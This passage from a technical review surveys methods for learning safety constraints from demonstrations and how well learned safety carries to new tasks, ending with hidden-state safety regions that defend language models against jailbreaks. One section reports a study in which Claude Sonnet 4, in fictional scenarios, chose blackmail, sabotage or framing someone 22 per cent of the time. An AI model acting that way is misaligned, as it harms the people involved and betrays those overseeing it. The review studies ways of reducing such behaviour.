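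The lemma's claim that this determines the true cost up to its scale is too strong, because its equation uses only the differences between the experts' occupancy measures. The cancelling amounts described in the previous section contribute nothing to these differences, so adding them to the cost gives another solution. This is harmless in the original environment, because it shifts every policy's cost equally and the threshold can shift by the same amount. But the amounts no longer cancel in an altered environment, so the learned constraint may forbid the wrong policies there.

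The weaker condition, in Theorem 3.5, is that new tasks come from the same probability distribution as the demonstrated ones. If a candidate constraint would wrongly reject the expert's policy on more than a tenth of all tasks, the chance that it accepts that policy on all of 94 random tasks is less than 0.9^94, or about 1 in 20,000. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one such constraint does so is at most 5 per cent. Kim and colleagues use a looser bound, which requires more tasks, and apply similar reasoning to the true cost. For tasks of *T* steps, they conclude that the average return on new tasks is at most 2ε*T* below the experts', and that the average true cost is at most (3ε + ε̄)*T* above theirs. The tolerance ε shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and ε̄ shrinks as the game continues.

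These are averages over tasks, so a program that incurs a cost of 1 at every step on one task in a hundred, and behaves perfectly on the rest, raises the average cost by only 0.01*T*. The safety guarantee for the constraint from the game therefore also depends on the distribution of tasks, and an unusual task can void it. CoCoRL's policy is safe for any new reward function, so an unusual task can only lower its return.

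### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even when the demonstrations cover every situation, the learned constraint may forbid more than failure itself. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour towards a tree two metres away has not hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. Control engineers call the states in which the car has hit the tree the failure set. The backward reachable tube also includes all the states from which a crash is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that methods like the game recover the tube rather than the failure set.

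Anyone who never hits the tree must also stay out of the tube, the set of states from which a crash is inevitable. An expert trying to avoid only the tree therefore has the same best policies as one trying to avoid the whole tube, and we cannot tell them apart from demonstrations.

Their Theorem 4.2 works this out for one round of the game with an ideal opponent. The opponent gives each state the score

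$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The learner has no constraint yet and visits everything, so the score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. If the expert visits every state from which a crash is still avoidable, the infinite scores mark the backward reachable tube. If the expert leaves out some of these states, the formula forbids them too. This is the same excess of caution that Kim and colleagues found with a single task.

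Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. One version of the car could change speed and turn quickly, and a sluggish version had less than half as much control. Each had about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver. The learned constraint resembled the true tube for both cars and was larger for the sluggish one, although the obstacle was the same. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations did not cover.

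The constraint therefore depends on the dynamics of the car that provided the demonstrations. If an agile car uses a constraint learned from a sluggish car, it stays out of places where it could easily have stopped or turned, and earns less return. A constraint learned from a very agile car covers little more than the obstacle itself. A sluggish car can use it without being too cautious, but has to plan far enough ahead to see when it will no longer be able to stop.

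Qadri and colleagues' assumptions imply that a constraint learned from a moderately agile car would not make a sluggish one too cautious, although they write that it would. They assume that the moderate car's tube is part of the sluggish car's tube. A sluggish car that never hits the obstacle stays out of its own tube, and therefore out of the smaller one, so the added constraint rules out none of its safe policies. Only transfer to a more agile car reduces return.

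They suggest two ways to make such constraints transfer better. One is to learn constraints from cars with different dynamics and forbid only the states that every learned constraint forbids, which should leave roughly the obstacle itself. The other is to define the constraint on features that don't depend on the dynamics, which is how CoCoRL's hull still applies when the traffic changes.

### Better-rewarded behaviour from a learned model

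In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the search for better alternatives on robots whose equations of motion are unknown. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), learns the constraint from safe expert runs alone.

The program first trains a network on the experts' recorded steps to predict how the robot moves. It then takes stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations, randomly alters the actions in 64 ways and predicts where each altered sequence would lead, so no real robot has to carry it out. If the predicted reward, including an estimate of the reward after the sequence ends, is higher than for the expert's own actions, the program treats the sequence as a violation.

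The rest of the training uses the experts' steps and is based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, if a small change to that solution would still raise the reward, a constraint must rule that change out. Both parts of the training were needed, because training only on altered sequences produced constraints that rejected every step in a test dataset, and training only on the experts' steps produced constraints that were too permissive for four of the five simulated robots.

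The labels on the altered sequences depend on strong assumptions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a sequence with a higher reward than the expert's must break the limit somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and the predictions of motion and later reward are exact. If the expert has overlooked a better safe action, the program learns to forbid that action. If the predictions are wrong, the program may label safe behaviour as a violation or miss an unsafe sequence.

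They compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, a 2024 method whose training data also included 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. The table shows the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step run. The last column gives the share of selected sequences that really broke the hidden limit at least once.

| Robot and limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Selected sequences with a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
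| Four-legged robot, speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 100% |
| Four-legged robot, joint movement | 82.3 | 15.3 | 100% |
| One-legged hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 92% |
| Two-legged runner ("cheetah"), position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 95% |
| Two-legged walker, speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100% |

The percentages in the last column are high, but the random changes to the actions were large, and many such changes might break a limit whether or not they raise the reward. The researchers compare the violation rate of the selected sequences with that of the possibly unsafe dataset, not with that of the rejected sequences, so it is unclear how much the reward test contributes. For the two speed limits, the task also rewards the speed that the limit restricts, so a higher reward is an unusually good sign of a violation.

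Training for the final policies of all these robots still included the possibly unsafe dataset, with the learned constraint filtering out steps it classified as unsafe. The tests used the same reward function to learn the constraint and to evaluate it, so they do not measure transfer to a new task.

The method depends on knowing the reward accurately. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned approximation, the cheetah's violations rose from 54 to 134 steps per run. Training the approximation to match both the values and the slopes of the true reward reduced violations to 51 steps, but this requires knowing those slopes.

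Knowing the form of the constraint greatly reduces the data required. In a separate experiment, the researchers specified that the limit was a minimum position and left only its value to be learned. One expert run was then enough to estimate the cheetah's limit as −2.98, close to the true value of −3. For a four-legged robot with the same true limit, the same approach gave −2.05, which would keep the robot out of the safe region between −3 and −2.05.

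### Forty human demonstrations per task

SafeQIL (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) changes how a program estimates the future reward of each action, instead of using an explicit constraint. A separate network measures how closely the current state resembles the demonstrated ones. In familiar states, the estimate uses the task's reward. In unfamiliar states, it uses a penalty instead, and training lowers any estimate that exceeds the value of a comparable demonstrated step. Actions that lead back to familiar states still score well, so the program can learn to recover after leaving them.

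People used a keyboard to record 40 safe demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The table compares SafeQIL with the human demonstrators and with a standard algorithm that ignores safety. The algorithms' figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Task | Cost without safety | SafeQIL's cost | Human cost | SafeQIL's return | Human return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
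| Reach a goal among hazards | 49.2 | 34.2 | 0 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 0 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 0 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, by 30 to 93 per cent, but it was still far less safe than the demonstrators on all of them. It matched their return only on the circling task. The effect of the cap on estimated values is also uncertain. Without the cap, the average cost on the goal task was slightly lower, at 29.0, but the cost varied much more between seeds.

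SafeQIL can leave the demonstrated states because it treats resemblance to them as a graded sign of safety rather than a strict boundary. But it counts the full reward in a dangerous state that closely resembles a demonstrated one, and it undervalues a safe state that looks unfamiliar. It also learns by acting in the environment, so it can break the limits during training. The tests used only tasks that people had demonstrated.

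### Comparisons and corrections

Other methods replace known rewards with more direct evidence about safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses pairs of recorded runs. For each pair, someone says which run is safer and labels each run safe or unsafe. The program needs no expert, but some runs must be unsafe. A "safe" label can lead the program to accept behaviour outside the hull, much as the answer to a question about (0.4, 0.4) does in the road example.

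The standard tool for learning from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If the learned costs of two runs are *C*₁ and *C*₂, it sets the probability that someone prefers the first run to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,C_1-C_2}}.$$

Such a model can rank every run correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth, which ends in an accident, costs 200. The average is 29, which exceeds the limit of 20. A model that assigns the accident run a cost of 60 and the others their correct costs ranks the runs in the same order, but its average is only 15, so the program accepts an unsafe policy.

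Li and colleagues reduce this error by training the score of every unsafe run to exceed a positive margin instead of just zero, which gives accidents more weight in the average. They tested the method on six robot tasks with five random seeds. On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, it had a final cost of 18.5 and a return of 23.4. The standard model had a higher return, 24.3, but exceeded the limit with a cost of 27.0. A program given the true costs had a cost of 20.7 and a return of 23.5.

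Too small a margin left the cost too high in these tests, and too large a margin made the program overcautious. The program adjusts the margin during training to match the share of runs that people label unsafe, but that share does not measure how serious the accidents are. The program also needs new labels as its behaviour changes. With the original labels alone, its cost on the navigation task was 22.7. The method assumes that people never make mistakes in their comparisons and labels. If they label dangerous runs safe, the program learns a looser limit. The experiments do not test a learned constraint on a new reward function.

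An observer who can see what an expert was about to do needs far less data to learn a constraint. Some robots have a safety filter, which changes the intended action as little as possible to respect a constraint. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) infer the constraint from the difference between the intended and corrected actions. If the obstacle is round and its radius is known, the direction of the correction shows which way the obstacle lies, and the filter's rule gives the distance. One observation is enough to locate the obstacle if the filter intervened and the robot can move freely in every relevant direction.

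Suppose a robot moves half a metre straight towards an obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. Its filter measures clearance as the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius, and lets this number fall by at most half in one step. If the filter allowed exactly that much, the new distance *t* satisfies

$$t^2-1=0.5\,\big((t+0.5)^2-1\big),$$

so the centre is 1.72 metres ahead. This result depends on knowing the filter's rule. If the filter really allows a fall of only 40 per cent, the centre is 2.14 metres ahead, and the observer has placed the obstacle more than 40 centimetres too close to the robot. The observer must also know the intended action. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues propose, teams of robots can calculate it because they share a goal and use the same planner. A person watching ordinary traffic sees only what the drivers finally do.

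## Whether trained agents carry imitated safety to new tasks

A neural network trained to imitate safe behaviour can act outside the hull of its demonstrations. If its input includes a description of the task, it outputs an action for any new task by extrapolating from the tasks in its training data. It needs no reward function or list of hazard features, but unlike CoCoRL, it does not guarantee that the result is safe.

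In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) examined whether safety is harder to carry over than the ability to do the task. They trained student networks to imitate either a safe teacher or a teacher that ignored safety, then compared each student's actions with its teacher's on new tasks.

### How sharply the best controller changes with the task

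Their theorem concerns linear control. The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as a boat's deviations from its course, and it changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where *u* is the steering action and *w* a disturbance. Each step costs *x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*, which penalises deviations and effort. The matrix *Q* defines the task by setting how much each deviation matters, and everything else stays fixed. For each *Q*, the best action is a matrix *K*(*Q*) times the current state, so a student that has to handle any task must learn the map from *Q* to *K*(*Q*).

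One such map, the ordinary controller, minimises the average cost under random disturbances. The other, the robust controller, minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size, and is the safe one here.

The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. When the map from tasks to controllers has a large constant, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so knowing the right controller for one is little help in finding the other's. In the worst case, doubling the constant means the training tasks must be half as far apart. That takes twice as many tasks if one number describes a task, and 1,024 times as many if ten numbers do.

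The difference is visible with a single boat. Suppose a tenth of any deviation remains after each step without steering. The rudder corrects a deviation *x* by *kx*, and each step costs *qx*² + *u*², where the task sets *q* between 0 and 1. The worst disturbance is then a long, steady push in one direction. The best values of *k* are:

| Weight on deviations, *q* | Ordinary *k* | Robust *k* |
|---|---|---|
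| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.1 |

The ordinary value rises gently over the whole range. The robust value equals *q*/0.9 until it reaches 0.1, where the rudder cancels all the remaining deviation, and then stays at 0.1. At its steepest, the robust map is 11 times as steep as the ordinary one.

Suppose a student has seen only the tasks *q* = 0 and *q* = 0.2, and interpolates linearly between their values of *k*. At *q* = 0.1, its *k* for the robust controller is 0.05, half the correct value, while its *k* for the ordinary controller is only about 8 per cent too low. Above *q* = 0.09, however, the robust controller is easier to learn than the ordinary one, because it is the same for every task. The Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest part of the map from *q* to *k*, so a larger constant doesn't mean that every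 new task is harder.

The theorem of Slutzky and colleagues states that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ge\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,\big(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

Here ‖*A*‖ is the largest share of a deviation that can remain after one step without steering, ‖*B*‖ measures how strongly steering acts, and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ is large when steering is lightly penalised. α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the directions of slowest unsteered recovery, strongest steering and least-penalised steering align. For the boat, the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 1.67, and the actual ratio is 11.

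The factor can be arbitrarily large because ‖*A*‖ is in the denominator. If only 1 per cent of the boat's deviation remained after each step, the ratio would rise to about 101, but mainly because the ordinary controller would hardly depend on the task. The robust map would be about as steep as before.

Three technical conditions limit the theorem's reach:

- The system must be very stable. The condition on ‖*A*‖ simplifies to ‖*A*‖ < 1/(1 + √2(1 + ‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)), which is always below 0.42. The system must therefore lose more than 58 per cent of any deviation at each step without steering.
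- The matrices *A*, *B* and *D* must be symmetric, and they must commute with one another and with *R*. The motion then splits into separate one-dimensional parts, like several independent boats.
- At least one of the directions that determine α must be open to disturbances and must not lose its whole deviation in a single step.

Even under these conditions, the factor can be below one, and then the theorem doesn't show that the safe map is steeper. In one of their simulated settings, this happens once ‖*A*‖ exceeds about 0.24. Their estimates of the actual ratio were still above one throughout, including in random systems that didn't meet the conditions.

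### Students of safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues then trained students in three settings. The first was linear control with ten-dimensional states, where they trained each student on 800 tasks and tested it on 200 others.

In the second experiment, a small network flew a simulated quadcopter towards a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against worst-case wind with a force of up to a fifth of the quadcopter's weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on ten new ones. Forbidden zones, which the theorem doesn't cover, can also make a map steep, because moving the target slightly can switch the best route from one side of a cube to the other.

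In the third, the student was LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model that filled in customer records through a simulated web browser. Its teacher was the much larger GPT-5.2, run either with seven safety rules in its instructions or with none. The rules required, for example, a warning before saving personal data or entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The student never saw the rules and could learn them only from the teacher's actions. It was trained on 24 kinds of task, such as creating an account, and tested on six others.

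| Setting | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | robust | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Linear control | ordinary | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | withstands wind | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| Customer records | follows safety rules | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer records | has no safety rules | 15.8% | 16.9% |

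For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of actions that don't exactly match the teacher's. The error on seen tasks is measured on new situations within those tasks.

Students did about equally well on seen tasks with either kind of teacher. On new tasks, students of the safe teacher had errors about 119 times as large as students of the other teacher in linear control, six to eight times as large for the quadcopter, and about one and a half times as large for customer records.

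A second linear experiment gave the student the correct controller for each of 64,000 tasks, which removed any error from having too few examples per task. The error on new tasks was still 12.7 per cent for the robust controller, compared with 0.14 per cent for the ordinary one. With twenty-dimensional states, the robust controller was harder to fit even on the training tasks, with an error of 1.9 per cent compared with 0.5, and this explains some of the gap on new tasks in that case.

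These errors measure how much a student differs from its teacher, not how often it has accidents, and a student can differ without being less safe. Suppose one controller steers two independent boats, and the waves have a limited total energy. The worst waves all strike the more vulnerable boat, so the controller can steer the other boat differently, within some range, without changing the worst-case performance. A student that steers that boat differently from its teacher, but within this range, has a positive error and is exactly as robust as its teacher.

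Exact matching also exaggerates the error for customer records, because it counts a reworded warning as a mistake. Following the rules made the safe teacher take about 14 per cent more steps than the other teacher. These extra steps make up 12 per cent of its actions, so mistakes on them alone could account for the whole gap of nine percentage points. Some of those mistakes may have been missing warnings and others reworded ones. The researchers had programs that could check whether an agent kept each rule, but they compared the students only by exact matching.

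The quadcopter results could also understate the danger. The test put the student in states that its teacher had reached, so it doesn't show whether small errors would add up and carry the student into a forbidden cube.

Slutzky and colleagues conclude that further training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for descriptions of tasks and safety that make the relationship between them simpler. In the boat example, if a student knew that the robust *k* rises in a straight line from zero and then stays constant, it would need only two tasks, one from each part, to get every other task right. The results are therefore evidence that safety is hard to carry over by imitation, but they don't show that it is impossible.

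### Collisions on new tasks

In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted actual collisions. They trained robot models, which turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements, to imitate 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations. In one group of test tasks, the arm had to move around a human hand holding an object, and the hand poses and objects had not appeared in the demonstrations.

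The best model, π0.5, collided in 10.0 per cent of trials and completed the task in 51.3 per cent. A planner with privileged information about the scene had no collisions and completed the task in 87 per cent. π0.5 collided in 12.7 per cent of trials when trained on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, so ten times as much data reduced collisions by only about a fifth.

In another group of tasks, where the arm had to avoid clutter on a table, the same model collided in 2.7 per cent of trials under the original conditions, 3.3 per cent with unfamiliar objects and 6.3 per cent with new object positions. The new positions hardly changed the share of completed tasks, which fell from 58.0 to 56.3 per cent, so tracking only completed tasks would have missed most of the loss of safety.

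If the demonstrated policies never collide, a hull with a feature that counts collisions would rule out collisions, but it may not contain any policy that completes the new task.

When Cui and colleagues removed all the obstacles, the model headed straight for the target, a behaviour absent from its demonstrations, instead of copying the detours. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a paper on robots of the same kind, states that imitation learning reproduces only behaviours represented in its data, which is close to Kim and colleagues' objection to CoCoRL. The obstacle-free test shows that this claim is too strong for a network trained on varied data. The collision figures do fit the paper's warning that such a network cannot guarantee safe execution.

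Programs that learn by trial and error rather than imitation can have the same problem. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested programs trained this way to manage diabetes in simulated patients. Programs that kept within safety limits during training often broke them with new patients. A filter that predicted the effects of each action and blocked unsafe ones restored much of the safety. New patients change the environment rather than the task, as did the change that made the stored policies unsafe in Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation.

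### Adding reasons or feedback to the demonstrations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that demonstrations alone did little to make a language model safer. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

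When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, although the assistant resisted in both sets. A much smaller dataset, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, lowered the rate to about 1 per cent. This dataset also gave the best results in a broader test of misbehaviour, even though its situations were less like those in the first test.

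The improvement depended on what the answers said, not only on the advice format. In the last step of preparing that dataset, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports better transfer from training on reasons, in small experiments such as carrying a formatting rule over from mathematics to other questions.

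When demonstrations are ambiguous, explaining the reasons behind them can help a learner generalise correctly. In a toy experiment, Anthropic taught two models different values that could explain the same preferences about cheese, then gave both models identical demonstrations of those preferences. Each model applied its own values to new subjects such as art and transport. In the road example, the learner could find out from an explanation whether the limits are separate or joint, but a wrong explanation would mislead it just as effectively.

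Feedback about violations also carries over in part. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trained an agent on banking and travel tasks, using rewards from a program that checked whether it followed the rules. On office tasks outside the training data, the agent's violation rate fell from 34.8 to 16.7 per cent. The office tasks had their own rules but, like the travel tasks, included the principle that the agent shouldn't act on a target the user hadn't named.

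In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), safety feedback on one kind of task lowered the violation rate on another to 27.4 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for an agent trained only to do the task. The largest drop is in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which used safety examples from 55 file-handling tasks to protect agents working with eight other sets of tools, including databases and online shops. The success rate of attacks on agents using those other tools fell from 41–63 per cent, depending on the model, to 0–7 per cent.

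These results show that safety can carry over to new tasks when training also includes information about what is unsafe. They don't contradict Slutzky and colleagues' results, because the students in that work learned only from a teacher's actions. Safety is still far from guaranteed, with violation rates of 16.7 and 27.4 per cent.

### A safe region inside a language model

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, combine a trained network with an explicit safe set. They cite Lindner and colleagues' hull as motivation, but draw their region around a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. A state counts as safe if it satisfies

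$$\phi_k\cdot\tilde{\mathbf f}\le\tilde\xi_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

where **f̃** is a list of features that a small added network calculates from the hidden state. Each inequality is one flat side of the region, which they call a safety polytope. Computing a hull with Quickhull is impractical here because the hidden states have up to 4,096 dimensions, so they learn the sides by gradient descent instead.

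The training data consist of texts labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushes every safe text inside all the polytope's sides and every unsafe text outside at least one. CoCoRL's hull stops at the outermost safe examples, but the polytope extends through space with no examples until unsafe ones limit it. Without unsafe examples, a region that accepted everything would satisfy the training objective.

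In the road example, suppose the program has the three safe drivers and one unsafe example at (0.8, 0.8), and it draws its boundary at *x* + *y* = 1, halfway between the triangle and the unsafe point. It would then accept (0.4, 0.4), which the hull rejects even though it is safe under separate limits. But it would also accept (0.9, 0), where the driver speeds more than twice as much as the limit allows.

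Another difference is that CoCoRL checks a policy's average behaviour, while the polytope method checks individual hidden states as the model generates text. If a state falls outside the polytope, the program moves it towards the nearest point inside before the model generates the next word. Lindner and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to this procedure, and Chen and colleagues have no comparable guarantee.

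They tested it against nine kinds of attacks designed to make a model produce harmful text. For each model, the training data came from the three most effective kinds, excluding one they kept for testing. The averages below cover all nine.

| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

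Scores on a general knowledge test stayed almost the same. However, the method made the models, particularly Ministral-8B, produce incoherent text under many attacks, so some of the blocked attacks may have ended in nonsense instead of a sensible refusal.

An ordinary neural network of similar size was better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones on all three models, but worked less well for correcting the hidden states. Classifying a state as unsafe isn't enough to correct it, because correction also requires finding which way to move the state.

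Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that the region can be much simpler if the program first learns better features. Chen and colleagues needed 20 to 30 sides for good protection. With the new features and a separate region for each kind of harm, two sides were enough for 12 of 14 kinds on a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, usually with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. The test texts came from the same dataset as the training texts, so these figures don't measure how well the regions work against new attacks or new kinds of harm.
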